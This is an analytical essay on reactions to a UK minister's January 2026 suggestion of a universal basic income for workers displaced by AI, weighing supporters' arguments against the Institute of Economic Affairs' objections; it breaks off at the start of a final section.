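# Responses to Lord Stockwood's January 2026 remarks on universal basic income and AI job losses

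## What Lord Stockwood said and what a universal basic income is

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment from the state to every individual, with no means test and no requirement to look for work. In late January 2026 Lord Stockwood, then the UK's investment minister, told the Financial Times that "some sort of" UBI might be part of the answer for workers whose industries disappear because of artificial intelligence. The remark changed no policy, but it revived an old debate. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, rejected the idea, and other commentators warned that people would come to depend on the state or on whoever owns the AI.

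The two sides disagree about whether AI will destroy jobs permanently or only move people between them, whether people work less when they receive money without conditions, and whether the state should pay everybody or spend the money on something narrower. Stockwood's wording complicates these disagreements because it fits more than one policy.

### The minister and the interview

Jason Stockwood came to government from the technology industry. His official biography, *Lord Stockwood*, lists leadership and board roles at the travel sites lastminute.com and Skyscanner, the dating site Match.com and the online insurance broker Simply Business, as well as investments in technology start-ups. He grew up in public housing in Grimsby, a port town in the north of England, with a single mother who worked several jobs. In 2017 he led the sale of Simply Business for $490 million, according to O'Donnell's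 (2026) report for the broadcaster GB News, *Universal basic income backed by Labour minister*. He became a minister on 6 September 2025. He became a Labour life peer on 9 October, according to *Lord Stockwood*, a profile on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

Lord Stockwood was not responsible for benefits, which belong to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). He was a minister in both the business department and the Treasury, but the duties in the government's description of his post, *Minister of State (Minister for Investment)*, all concern investment: investor relations, investment events and the Office for Investment. In *Investment minister Jason Stockwood*, an interview with the London business newspaper City AM, he presented himself as something of an outsider to politics and said he was trying to stay away from it. He also traced his Labour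 values to a childhood of free school meals and the welfare state.

Still, the remark was probably deliberate. The Financial Times report, *Universal basic income needed to cushion blow from AI job losses*, listed preparing the country for rapid changes to society and work as one of his motives for taking the post. He had already suggested that technology companies could pay a windfall levy to fund UBI payments. In the same week as his remarks, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, also warned of "unusually painful" disruption to job markets. Earlier in January, the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, had spoken of a possible "new era of mass unemployment".

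Stockwood expected "bumpy" changes, and his firmest statement was that jobs lost straight away would call for "some sort of concessionary arrangement". He treated some kind of help as unavoidable, but this statement didn't mention UBI or any other named policy. Such an arrangement could be almost anything, from a bigger redundancy payment to a new benefit.

UBI came up in his next quoted sentence, which opens with "undoubtedly". Readers can easily apply that certainty to the UBI, and I think several headline writers did.

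Stockwood said there was undoubtedly a need to think carefully about how to "soft-land those industries that go away". He gave UBI as an example of where that thinking might lead, followed immediately by a lifelong mechanism "so people can retrain". The phrase "soft-land" suggests a temporary transition that workers get through safely before moving on to something else. Retraining is consistent with that reading, since people retrain to take another job.

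The newspaper then asked whether other colleagues in government were considering the need for a UBI. "People are definitely talking about it," he replied. He did not name these people or say they were considering one. Ministers and advisers talk about many ideas that no department is formally considering.

### Universal basic income and Universal Credit

Each part of the definition of a UBI rules out a feature of existing benefits. The payment goes to individuals, so a partner's salary does not affect it. It is paid regularly, not as a lump sum on redundancy. It continues "regardless of employment status" (eWeek, *Universal Basic Income Could Help Cushion UK Workers From AI Job Losses*, 2026), so finding a job does not end it. Rich people also receive it, though most designs take the money back. Big Issue's *Could Andy Burnham introduce a universal basic income?* (2026) explains that the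 payment would create a floor under everyone's income, and the tax system would recover it from people who earn enough not to need it. "Universal" therefore refers to who receives the payment, and far fewer people end up better off.

Unlike a universal basic income, Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, has a means test, so a claimant's income and savings determine whether they get it and how much. It also has conditionality, meaning that many claimants must meet duties such as looking for work to keep their money. People can claim it in or out of a job. In January 2026, 3.1 million claimants (37.8 per cent) were in employment, according to an answer by the employment minister, Diana Johnson, in Westminster Brief's *Universal Credit*. In a January debate that Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, the Labour MP Rachael Maskell said a proposed minimum of £120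 for a single person was £28 more than such a person receives, which puts the existing basic rate at £92 a week. Johnson replied that an above-inflation rise was coming in April, and that the government had to balance support for those in need against work incentives and value for the taxpayer.

A paralegal might lose her job because her firm now uses software to read contracts. If she claims Universal Credit, officials look at her savings and her partner's earnings, and she may get little or nothing. If she qualifies, she will normally have to search for work, and once she finds some, her payment shrinks as her wages grow. Under a UBI, she would get the money before she lost her job, while she was out of work and in her next job. Her partner and the head of the firm would get it too.

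Supporters see the lack of a means test as central to a UBI. Lee (2026), in *A Working State Needs a Basic Income*, an opinion piece for the Basic Income Earth Network, argues that means-tested benefits work against progress because they start when someone's circumstances turn bad and shrink as those circumstances improve. A UBI avoids this by also paying many people who don't need the money.

### Help for some workers, or a payment for all

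Stockwood was talking about people in "industries that go away". A scheme for them would be targeted, and it could end when a worker found a new job or finished a course. It would not be a UBI by the ordinary definition, because only people who had lost jobs to AI would qualify.

That condition would also be hard to check. Employers rarely cut jobs for one reason, and they have their own motives for naming or not naming AI. Amazon confirmed 16,000 corporate job cuts in the week of Stockwood's interview, on top of 14,000 the previous October, and had earlier said the reductions were not about AI, as Rogelberg (2026) reported for Fortune in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*. An official deciding whether a former Amazon manager counts as a displaced worker (someone whose job has gone because a technology now does it) would have to accept the company's account or find grounds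 to overrule it. The official would also have to decide whether the condition covers a café owner who lost customers when the office next door cut jobs.

A real UBI avoids this problem because nobody has to prove anything. But it would also pay nurses, plumbers and everyone else whose job AI had not affected, and it would keep paying them after the displaced workers no longer needed help. That makes it a strange way to provide a soft landing, unless one expects the disruption to be so wide or so long that separating affected people from unaffected people stops making sense.

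On balance, Stockwood's words fit targeted, transitional help better than an actual UBI. "Concessionary", "soft-land" and "retrain" all suggest such help, and "some sort of" is loose enough to include it. His earlier suggestion about a levy is slight evidence for the other reading, because someone who has thought about how to fund UBI payments probably has the actual policy in mind. He may not have settled the matter, which would be reasonable in a newspaper interview.

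The difference matters for judging his critics. The cost of paying every adult in the country is a serious objection to a UBI but hardly applies to a fund for former call-centre staff. The fear of permanent dependence is also a much stronger objection to a payment for life than to eighteen months of support with a training course attached. However, a fund raises the problem of deciding who is eligible, which a UBI avoids.

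### How the reports differed

Other outlets reported on the interview on 29 January, and some made his remarks sound stronger than others did. Eastern Eye, a British Asian newspaper, was among the most careful. It wrote that the UK "could one day consider" a UBI, which people had "discussed, not adopted". The Guardian's *Universal basic income could be used to soften hit* also used "could". Digital Watch's *UK minister signals interest in universal basic income* reported that he suggested the policy as a tool, which is close to what he said. HRreview's *Universal basic income discussed as AI raises job-loss fears* reported that ministers were considering how to provide a soft landing. This is slightly stronger than his saying that they would have to think about it, but it keeps the aim of a soft landing separate from UBI as the method.

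The Financial Times went further than the remarks it quoted. Its headline called a UBI "needed", and its opening line described talks within government about introducing one. Stockwood said that some arrangement would have to exist, but he offered UBI as one possible form of it. His remark that "people are definitely talking about it" is weak evidence of talks about introducing one. The reporters heard the whole conversation, so they may have had grounds that they did not print.

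Outlets that worked from the published interview did not have this advantage. O'Donnell wrote that Stockwood had confirmed the government was "actively discussing the introduction" of the benefit, and that "colleagues" were talking about it. Stockwood had actually said "people" in reply to a question that used the word "colleagues". Rogelberg wrote that the government was "weighing" a UBI, under a headline in which the minister "calls for" one, and set the remarks beside a Morgan Stanley estimate of 8 per cent net job losses in Britain. The quoted remarks don't support "calls for" or "weighing", and they include no amount, start date or pilot scheme.

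In its headline, Fortune also linked Stockwood to Elon Musk, who has predicted that robots will make work optional and has proposed a "universal high income". The comparison is poor because Stockwood wanted a way for people to train for new jobs, whereas Musk imagines they will no longer need jobs.

### The government's position

The government had already answered questions about UBI several times before Stockwood joined it. On 17 February 2025 Stephen Timms, a minister at the DWP, told an MP that the department was not considering pilots (Parallel Parliament, *Basic Income*, 2025). The Treasury minister Emma Reynolds wrote on 30 June 2025 that UBI was "not a government policy" (Parallel Parliament). Two days later the DWP's Alison McGovern replied to a question comparing UBI with existing benefits as a way to reduce poverty, saying that the department was not considering UBI as "an alternative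 social security system" (Parallel Parliament, *Basic Income and Social Security Benefits*, 2025).

McGovern's phrase rules out replacing the benefits system with a UBI, but not obviously a special payment for displaced workers on top of that system, which may be what Stockwood meant. Whether he contradicted the DWP depends on which policy he had in mind.

No minister appears to have replied to his remarks directly. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, spoke about AI and jobs on Wednesday 28 January, the day before the interview spread. She accepted that "some jobs will go", expected AI to create more than it removed, and promised that the government would not leave people to cope alone. On 25 February, the Labour peer Lord Pitkeathley told the House of Lords that the government seemed not to have tested a scenario in which AI removes jobs much faster than new ones appear. Lord Leong, answering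 for the government, pointed to a new unit that monitors AI's effects on work and to a plan to teach AI skills to 10 million workers. He said that ministers were planning for "all possible outcomes", but nobody mentioned a UBI in the exchange, which Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2026) reproduces. An undated written answer, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Automation*, similarly says that there is little conclusive evidence that AI is reducing employment, and that the government is investing in training and lifelong learning in case it does. The retraining Stockwood suggested was therefore more or less government policy already, but no department visibly backed the income he suggested alongside it.

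Stockwood's ministerial posts ended on 21 July 2026. *Andy Burnham's cabinet* (Mahmood, 2026), published by Left Foot Forward, reports that Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister the day before. Stockwood remains a member of the Lords, according to UK Parliament's *Lord Stockwood*. Responsibility for the Office for Investment passed to Chris McDonald, whose government profile, *Chris McDonald MP* (2025), gives his title as Minister for Science, Innovation and Investment.

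Burnham has supported the idea of a UBI in the past, and Big Issue asked within two days of his taking office whether he would introduce one. His government has so far taken a different approach, and by late November it had backed a review of the benefits system by Alan Milburn, a former Labour health secretary. Milburn proposes a Youth Allowance for young people who accept obligations in return, and an income floor that would still be means-tested, as Lee notes with some regret.

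## The case for a basic income for workers displaced by AI

In the published parts of his interview, Stockwood did not explain why workers displaced by AI would need a basic income when Britain already has unemployment benefits. Supporters of the idea point mainly to uncertainty. AI may replace workers quickly, and nobody can predict which workers will lose their jobs or how long they will be out of work. Existing benefits reach people only after officials have checked their work records, savings or efforts to find a job. A payment to everyone would not require these checks, so it should reach displaced workers whoever they are.

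### Why supporters want a payment without conditions

The argument depends on AI moving fast, but not on technological unemployment, meaning lasting joblessness caused by machines replacing labour faster than new work appears. If jobs disappear more quickly than people can retrain, many workers will have a bad few years even if the economy eventually creates enough new jobs for all of them. Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, sees this danger in entry-level jobs, according to a summary of her work by the university's Ford School.

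Supporters expect AI to displace workers quickly because one system can do the work of many trades. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called it "a general labor substitute for humans", as Rogelberg reported. The mechanical loom put weavers out of work, but a weaver's daughter could become a clerk because the loom couldn't do clerical work. Software that can do the work of both clerks and paralegals leaves people with fewer other jobs to move into.

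For the same article, Rogelberg interviewed Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, though the article doesn't quote her on Stockwood's remarks. Marinescu thought a UBI could be a pragmatic response, given how little anyone knows about how many people will lose their jobs and how long they will be out of work. She worried about gaps in American unemployment insurance, which depends on a work record. Young people often have a short record or none, and AI may automate the junior jobs in which they would have built one. A graduate who would once have become a junior analyst may never get hired. She can't show that AI took her job, because no employer has made her redundant, and she has no work record to support a claim for unemployment insurance.

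This part of the argument is weaker in Britain. Universal Credit doesn't require a work record, so the same graduate could apply for it in Leeds. She might still fail the means test because of her savings or her partner's salary. The British case for a UBI therefore has to rely more on the faults of means tests and conditionality.

Many people who qualify for means-tested benefits never get them. In *Basic income and AI-induced unemployment*, a blog post for the free-market Adam Smith Institute, Axiotes, Woodruff and Santens estimate that around a quarter of eligible people miss out, which they attribute to bureaucracy. Child Benefit, which they count as unconditional, reaches almost everyone it should. A wave of redundancies would leave many people claiming means-tested benefits for the first time, and there is no obvious reason to think they would fare better. Britain has also come to rely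 more on means tests, whose share of spending on working-age welfare rose from 24 per cent in 1978 to 79 per cent in 2013, according to Institute for Fiscal Studies figures in *Universal Basic Income in London* (2025), a review by the elected London Assembly.

The review also cites the Welfare Conditionality Project, a British research programme, which concluded in 2018 that conditions on benefits were "largely ineffective" at getting people into paid work or helping them progress in it. Job-search rules would presumably do even less in a town where the main employer had just automated its offices. But this finding counts only against work-related conditions, since a government could drop job-search rules for displaced workers and still check their savings when deciding who qualifies.

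Axiotes and colleagues add that nobody knows what form the disruption will take. Mass unemployment would call for stronger unemployment insurance, whereas lower pay for people who kept their jobs would strain in-work benefits. A UBI would cover both cases, but so would Universal Credit. In Britain, the advantage of a UBI is mostly that it reaches people whom Universal Credit's means test and paperwork keep out.

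Even for those people, a UBI might replace only a small part of what they had lost. If it were set at the existing basic rate of Universal Credit, about £92 a week, it would come to roughly £4,800 a year. That would help a paralegal who had lost her job, especially if her partner's salary disqualified her from other support, but it wouldn't cover a mortgage she took out on a professional salary. A payment large enough to do that would have to go to everyone else as well. The argument is therefore a better case for an income floor for everyone than for the soft landing Stockwood described.

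### Stockwood's argument about wealth

Stockwood has also made an argument about inequality that doesn't depend on job losses. He accepted that AI could create a great deal of wealth, but saw a more immediate danger that it would entrench inequality and further enrich a "really small cohort of super-wealthy elites" who own the technology and the capital behind it. Rogelberg presents this remark alongside Stockwood's suggestion that the state tax technology companies to fund UBI payments.

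Stockwood made the funding suggestion before the January interview. Rogelberg gives no date or occasion for it, and the Financial Times said only that he had made it previously, so he may have made it before he became a minister. He had also called for a wealth tax. Eastern Eye's *UK may consider universal basic income as AI disrupts jobs* (2026) reports that he said he had not repeated those calls since joining the government, although he still criticised rich people who focus on paying as little tax as possible.

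The argument about wealth supports a real UBI much better than Lord Stockwood's talk of soft landings does. Suppose an accountancy firm adopts AI, keeps all its staff, freezes their pay and doubles its profits. None of the staff have been displaced, and retraining would not help them. A payment funded from the firm's profits would give them a share of the gains, and there would be no reason to end it after eighteen months.

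His worry has some precedent. Andrew White (2025), who has written a book in favour of a UBI, recalls that commentators on the early internet celebrated the opportunities it gave to small, innovative companies. In the end, large corporations benefited most.

Concentrated wealth is a reason to redistribute, but people who accept that could still prefer to spend the money on something other than a basic income. A government could tax AI profits to fund schools or buses. Stevenson proposes a "digital dividend" that would move some of the wealth from AI towards people with low and middle incomes, which is narrower than a payment to all. Moneywise reports that OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI produces. To explain why redistribution should be a regular cash payment to everyone, supporters need their other arguments, mainly the gaps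 in existing benefits.

### Whether the winners would pay

Marinescu thought that taxing companies that benefit from AI would also slow their adoption of the technology, giving workers more time to find jobs elsewhere. This was awkward for Stockwood, whose post involved attracting investment to Britain. Slower adoption would also reduce the AI profits available to tax, which makes it harder to say whether a levy could raise enough.

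She also feared that people who benefit from AI would later ask "why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?" For now, she said, nobody knows exactly who will win and who will lose. House insurance works for a similar reason, because people buy it before a fire, when any of them might need it. On this reasoning, a government that wants a levy should agree it early. But the leading AI companies probably already have a fair idea of whether they will win or lose.

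According to Moneywise, Anthropic's chief executive has suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" could finance a UBI. Yet when Fortune (2026) asked Anthropic and OpenAI whether they supported proposed AI taxes or forms of public ownership, neither responded. Bill Gates has called for taxes on robots and on AI tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies measure usage, because he thinks the tax system encourages employers to replace people with machines. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his firm would pay a 10 per cent tax on its token use, though it has much less to lose from such a tax than the companies that sell the tokens.

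Businesses have a selfish reason to want something like a UBI. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, cites the futurist Martin Ford, who argues that demand will fall if jobs no longer put money in consumers' pockets and nothing else does. This is true of business as a whole, but each company would prefer its rivals to pay, because it benefits from its customers' spending whether or not it helped to fund that spending. Ford's point is therefore a reason for a compulsory tax and gives little hope that companies would contribute voluntarily.

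Mureithi, writing for the Basic Income Earth Network in November 2026, is also wary of technology leaders who offer to support a basic income. A guaranteed payment could help powerful companies win public acceptance of the disruption while a few people kept the ownership and most of the gains. This is close to Stockwood's concern about elites, so a UBI could go ahead without solving the problem he raised.

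### Support and doubt on the left

On 27 March, two months after the interview, *Towards Human Flourishing* (Hutchinson, 2026) made a Labour case for a UBI on the website of Mainstream, a group within the party. The article gives Hutchinson's own views and doesn't mention Stockwood. Hutchinson is a former detective who now manages AI products at a technology company.

The article's main theme is stability. Hutchinson argues that people who are unsure about their future put their energy into getting through the present and stop doing things that would help them in the long run. Trade unions and the National Health Service (NHS) made life more predictable, and a UBI would continue that tradition. It would also free people to care for elderly parents, help a local charity or start a business. Scott Santens, who co-wrote the Adam Smith Institute post, similarly wrote in a January 2026 essay that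 a society becomes brittle when people feel that one bad month could ruin them (Santens, 2026).

Hutchinson's evidence on jobs is less helpful. Graduate positions at Britain's 100 leading employers had fallen by a quarter in three years, and unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds was 16.1 per cent. But Hutchinson attributes the state of the job market to slow growth, underinvestment and global competition, among other things, and says the longer-term effect of AI has yet to appear. The figures are a decent reason to improve the safety net for young people, but they don't show that AI has made a UBI necessary. Hutchinson also cites Richard Nixon's 1969 plan for payments to poor American families, which is an odd precedent for a UBI because limiting payments to poor families requires a means test.

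The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2026) shared the opening of The Guardian's report on Stockwood's remarks without comment. Other campaigners had already argued for a UBI. According to Tax Research UK, a UBI is at the core of *Act Now*, the domestic programme of the Common Sense Policy Group, a British group that formed around the 2024 general election.

The left is divided over a UBI. Schouwenburg, in *After AI*, presents it as a workable response to a declining need for workers, but concedes that many on the left are suspicious of it. Anna Coote of the New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, gave one reason when she told the London Assembly in 2025 that a government spending so heavily on a UBI won't have the money for the other things that make life bearable.

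Coote also expected landlords in London to raise rents if everyone had a basic income. Otto Lehto and Guy Standing, two academics who favour the policy, accepted the point and said a basic income would probably need to come with measures to reduce housing costs. This is a problem mainly for a universal payment. If only a few displaced workers got help, most tenants would have no extra money, so landlords would find it harder to raise rents.

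### The free-market argument

Free-market think tanks also disagree about basic income. The Institute of Economic Affairs rejected Stockwood's idea, while the Adam Smith Institute had advocated a basic income for years, at first to simplify the welfare system. The post by Axiotes and colleagues is undated, but it cites a forecast of benefit spending for 2023–24, so it was probably written in 2023, well before Stockwood's remarks.

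Their best argument is that Universal Credit already contains a tax that most people don't notice. Some claimants lose 55p of benefit for every extra pound they earn. Axiotes and colleagues say that this is equivalent to an unconditional payment combined with a 55 per cent tax on recipients, and the arithmetic is right. A woman who would get £100 a week with no earnings, and who then earns £100, loses £55 of benefit and ends up with £145. She would also have £145 if she kept the whole benefit and paid 55 per cent tax on her wages. This matters to people who dislike the high taxes that a UBI might require, because the existing system already imposes something similar on some of the poorest workers.

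They overstate the similarity, however, when they say that a UBI differs only in being easier to administer. In the example, the woman's benefit runs out once she earns about £182 a week, and the 55 per cent rate stops there. People who earn more than that would still receive a UBI, and the taxes that fund it would have to reach much further up the income scale. A UBI would also remove the conditions attached to the benefit.

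Axiotes and colleagues admit that broad income tax rises would discourage some work, and they consider other sources of funding. They estimate that a 1 per cent tax on land values would fund £24 a week per person, and a carbon tax of £100 a tonne would fund another £11. The combined £35 is a little over a third of the existing basic rate of Universal Credit.

They would introduce a UBI over five to ten years, and only while abolishing much of the existing benefits system. This is the liberal case for replacing welfare bureaucracy, and many supporters on the left reject it. Standing told the London Assembly that he did not want to dismantle the welfare state and that disability benefits should continue on top of a basic income. But a UBI removes less bureaucracy if more benefits are kept. The London Assembly also cites a 2017 simulation by the Bath Institute for Policy Research in which replacing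 most existing benefits with a basic income caused many people to lose significant amounts of income, with the greatest losses in the poorer half of the population.

The post also assumes much of what its critics dispute, namely that AI will be able to do every human task to a superhuman standard and that no other jobs with a liveable income will replace the lost ones. Given those assumptions, a UBI looks sensible, and the post calls on officials to start preparing for one. Santens goes further in a quotation at the top of the post, saying that a UBI makes sense even without AI that capable. The joint argument gives less support to introducing one now for the first few industries that AI disrupts, which were the ones Stockwood was discussing.

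### Public opinion

Half of Londoners supported introducing a basic income in the capital, and 59 per cent supported at least a trial, according to a YouGov poll for the London Assembly's 2025 review. Yet 64 per cent thought the UK government could not afford one. To fund it, 32 per cent favoured spending cuts and 29 per cent favoured tax rises. Only 31 per cent wanted it to cover all basic living costs, while half preferred a smaller sum that people would top up with other income. The smaller sum would leave a displaced worker needing another job fairly soon.

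Two nonprofits, the Windfall Trust and the Collective Intelligence Project, asked people to choose between a world with guaranteed jobs and one with guaranteed income. TIME (2026) reported in April that 52 per cent chose jobs and 39 per cent chose income. The choice was hypothetical, and someone who prefers a guaranteed job may still want an income while looking for work. But the result suggests Stockwood was wise to mention retraining in the same sentence as a UBI.

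## The Institute of Economic Affairs' case against

Much of the British case for a UBI relies on the faults of the existing benefits system. Some of Stockwood's sharpest critics, at the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), acknowledge those faults. The IEA is an educational charity and free-market think tank. Lord Hannan, whom it later chose as its director general, says it "set Britain free" after it opened in 1955, according to the IEA's *Lord Hannan of Kingsclere to become Institute of Economic Affairs Director General*.

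The institute's staff replied to Stockwood twice within days of his interview. On 30 January 2026 the institute released a 43-minute podcast, *Can Britain's Economy Recover?*, in which its head of media, Reem Ibrahim, talked to Lord Frost, then its director general, and Kristian Niemietz, its editorial director. They discussed Britain's weak growth and whether AI makes a UBI necessary. Niemietz made the argument about UBI in more detail on 1 February in *Universal Basic Income?*, an edition of the institute's newsletter.

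Three members of the institute's staff rejected the idea, but neither reply is an official position. The podcast comes with a notice that the views are those of the speakers alone, and Niemietz's author note reads "Views my own". Stephen Davies's *Universal Basic Income* (2019), an earlier paper from the institute, includes a standard notice that the institute "has no corporate view".

### How Niemietz summarised Stockwood

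Niemietz opens with the Financial Times's line that Stockwood had revealed talks within government about introducing a UBI. He leaves out the end of that sentence, which said the payment would support workers "in industries likely to be wiped out by AI", as *Universal basic income needed to cushion blow from AI job losses* shows. He then writes that "Stockwood and his allies" believe AI will lead to mass unemployment and that a UBI is the best way to cushion the blow.

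This is stronger than anything Stockwood said in the published interview. He spoke of jobs that go immediately and industries that go away. An industry can disappear without mass unemployment if its workers find jobs elsewhere, and his interest in retraining suggests that he expected many of them to do so. The phrase "mass unemployment" is in the Financial Times report, but in a quotation from Sadiq Khan. Stockwood didn't call a UBI the best option either, but mentioned it alongside retraining in the sentence that Rogelberg quotes. He named no allies and referred only to people who were talking about the idea.

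Niemietz had some excuse for exaggerating, since the newspaper's headline called a UBI "needed", but the exaggeration weakens the first half of his reply. Even if AI doesn't cause mass unemployment, it could still harm a town full of call-centre workers, which is closer to what Stockwood was talking about. The second half is less affected, because a UBI has the same drawbacks whatever reason a minister gives for it.

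### Jobs that move between industries

Niemietz begins by explaining why new technology does not usually cause unemployment. People can describe the same event as "massive job losses" or "massive efficiency improvements" in an industry, and only the first sounds bad. If firms in the industry compete, the savings eventually reach customers as lower prices. Customers then spend the money they save on things they couldn't previously afford, and somebody has to provide those things. Jobs move from one industry to another, while total employment stays about the same.

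As an invented example, suppose that households in a region spend £4 million a year on routine legal paperwork, and that 100 people do the work at a cost of £40,000 each. AI then allows 50 people to do all of it. Assume that the software is free and the law firms have no other costs, so the paperwork now costs £2 million to produce. One firm cuts its prices to win clients, the others follow, and households end up paying £2 million. They spend the £2 million they save on restaurant meals and gym classes, which pays for 50 new jobs at £40,000 each. The region still has 100 jobs, and its households get the same paperwork as before plus the meals and classes.

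Niemietz's real example is also about restaurants. In the 1950s, Britain's official survey of family spending had no category for dining out, because people spent so little on it. Households spent most of their budgets on necessities. Britain has since become rich enough to support a large hospitality industry, and Niemietz says one could tell a similar story about leisure and entertainment in general.

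The example is good evidence that people find new things to buy when they get richer. Philip Booth made a related point in *The case against a Universal Basic Income (UBI)*, which the IEA published in May 2018. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century or so people would need to work only 15 hours a week. Booth observed that almost 90 years later people worked only a little less than in 1930, because they had used most of the extra productivity to live better.

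However, the result depends on assumptions, including one Niemietz states himself, that the industry is "reasonably competitive". The law firms in the example may compete fiercely but buy their software from one of very few suppliers. If the supplier charges them £1.6 million a year, the paperwork costs £3.6 million, households save only £400,000, and their extra spending creates 10 jobs instead of 50. The supplier's staff and shareholders will spend much of the £1.6 million somewhere, so the other 40 jobs may still be created, but they may well be abroad, in California for example. This relates to Stockwood's worry about a small group owning the technology, which Niemietz doesn't discuss.

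The new work also has to be done by people. Suppose law firms do pass on the full £2 million, but restaurants and gyms have automated too, and only a tenth of what customers spend there goes on staff. The £2 million then pays £200,000 in wages, enough for five jobs. The owners of the machines receive most of the rest, but spending it will create few jobs if machines also make most of what they buy.

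Past technologies rarely caused this problem because each could do only some kinds of work. The disagreement about AI is largely over whether it will be limited in the same way. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, 2026) describes one camp that sees AI as a normal technology, gradually moving workers between jobs, and another that expects it to displace much of the working class within a decade. Niemietz leans towards the first camp but doesn't insist on it. To people who say that AI differs from the computers of the 1980s and the internet of the 1990s, he answers "Maybe so", and he accepts that this would be a good reason "to do something", but not that a UBI is the right response.

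Stockwood's firmest statement was that there would have to be some arrangement for people whose jobs go immediately. If Niemietz would also do something, as he concedes, the two men disagree less about AI than Niemietz's opening suggests.

Even if AI is a normal technology, the people who lose their jobs may not get the new ones. The 50 people who used to prepare legal documents might be in their fifties and live a long way from the new gyms. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* cites research by the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on American telephone operators. Automation hurt the women who were operators when it arrived, but not later generations, because they went into other occupations. Niemietz says that the pattern he describes is hard to see in the short term and "crystal clear" in long-term figures. His restaurant figures cover about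 three generations, but a redundant paralegal would need money for rent immediately.

Davies had already separated these two questions in his 2019 paper for the institute. He wrote that most economists suspected AI would eventually create more jobs than it destroyed, but that the disruption would still be large and governments would have to work out how to help its "short-term victims". Stockwood raised a very similar problem six years later. Niemietz gives a good reason to expect total employment to recover, but says little about the people who lose out in the meantime.

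None of this makes a UBI the right way to help them. The Argument's article itself recommends strengthening unemployment insurance, on the grounds that it already exists in every American state and responds automatically when people lose their jobs.

### The "self-indulgence economy"

Niemietz agrees with UBI's supporters that people want to accomplish things, and he expects them to stay busy rather than stop working and watch television, as critics often predict. He objects that a UBI would "sever the link" between what people do and what others will pay for, creating what he called in the podcast a "self-indulgence economy". Many more people, he argues, would try to become novelists, musicians, actors or full-time political activists, all fields that already have too many people.

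Wages are one way people find out what others want. A plumber in a town with too few plumbers can charge more, which encourages others to learn the trade. A novelist whose books nobody buys earns nothing and eventually has to find other work, but with a large enough basic income, the novelist could keep writing for decades.

"Sever" is too strong a word, however. *A universal basic income could be a price worth paying* (Bourne, 2018) uses the example of a £10,000 annual payment to every adult. Suppose someone can earn £40,000 as an accountant or £5,000 as a novelist. With the payment, these incomes become £50,000 and £15,000, so accountancy still pays £35,000 more before tax, but it becomes just about possible to live as a novelist. The taxes that fund the payment would also narrow the gap by taking more from the accountant. Some people would switch, but most would probably still want the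 higher income.

Niemietz's objection therefore depends heavily on the size of the payment, which he doesn't specify. At the existing basic rate of Universal Credit, roughly £4,800 a year, the novelist would have £9,800. Someone with a working partner or a paid-off house might manage on that, but a single novelist who rents would need another job and would have to write in their spare time. The objection is most serious for schemes generous enough to let people live on the payment alone.

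The kind of activity people would choose also matters. Niemietz's examples are crowded occupations that people enjoy. Hutchinson, making the Labour case for a UBI, chose caring for elderly parents, helping a charity and starting a business. An elderly father may need care even if nobody pays his daughter to provide it, so market demand is a poor guide to the value of such work. Still, a UBI would pay both carers and unread novelists, and neither Niemietz nor Hutchinson has evidence on how many of each there would be. Trials that count working hours can't settle this, since Niemietz already accepts that people would keep busy.

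His first two arguments fit together better than they may seem to. If spending moves from legal paperwork to restaurants, the restaurants will need people willing to take the new jobs. A basic income that let former paralegals write novels instead would slow the move between industries that Niemietz relies on. But if machines do nearly everything that customers will pay for, writing unpopular novels would waste little labour, because there would be little other use for it. The market-demand argument is therefore strong only if Niemietz is right about jobs and the people who say that AI is different are wrong.

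Some supporters of a UBI would accept his description and call it a success. Davies discusses the writer Paul Mason, who wants to separate income from work and let people work at what they now do as hobbies. Tom Kibasi, then at the centre-left think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research, made the harsher prediction about television. He expected many people to become couch potatoes and feared that those still working would resent them.

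### Payments to the rich

Niemietz admits that free-market supporters of a UBI "have a point" that means tests are bureaucratic and discourage work. He says he is "not exactly in love with that system", but he prefers it to a UBI.

He compares a UBI to giving every police force in the country an identical budget, regardless of how much crime each one faced or what wages it had to pay. The government could save on administration that way, but policing would get worse, because some forces would have more than they needed and others much less. A UBI would likewise pay the inventor James Dyson, the Duke of Westminster, J.K. Rowling and Rishi Sunak, and he can't see how that counts as efficient.

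But most designs for a UBI would take the money back from people like Sunak through tax, which needs no new means test because tax officials already know their incomes. If every police force got the same budget, nobody would tax back the money a quiet rural force didn't need, so the analogy fails as an objection to paying the rich. Who ends up better off depends on both the payment and the taxes, and Niemietz's list of famous names covers only the payment.

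Booth's IEA article contains a better version of the objection. About three-quarters of people live with somebody else, and many with little income of their own are not poor, because they share the income of a partner or parent. Britain taxes people individually, so it could recover a basic income from a hedge fund manager by raising his income tax, but not from his wife if she earns nothing and pays no income tax. The government could tax him enough to cover both payments, but a single manager on the same salary would then pay the extra too, unless the tax system took account of households.

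Booth finds the whole exercise absurd because the state would tax one member of a couple, pass the money through a bureaucracy and pay it to the other, even though the two probably share a bank account. He cites the economist John Kay, who put the tax rise needed to fund a basic income of a realistic size at roughly 27 percentage points of national income. About seven of those points would come from counting the existing tax-free allowance as government spending. People who get back most of what they pay wouldn't be 27 points worse off, but the higher rates could still affect whether they take a job or work longer hours.

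Booth assumes that couples share their money. Many do, but a woman whose husband controls the account may have nothing of her own, and a payment in her name would help her in a way that a benefit means-tested by household can't. The displaced paralegal has a milder version of this problem, since her partner's salary may disqualify her from Universal Credit. Booth would say that her household should support her. People who think losing a career should not also mean depending on a partner will disagree with him, and calculating the costs won't resolve that disagreement.

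### Extra needs and the difficulty of going back

According to the IEA's summary, the podcast speakers also objected that a UBI would fail particular groups who need additional support, and that a government could never reverse it.

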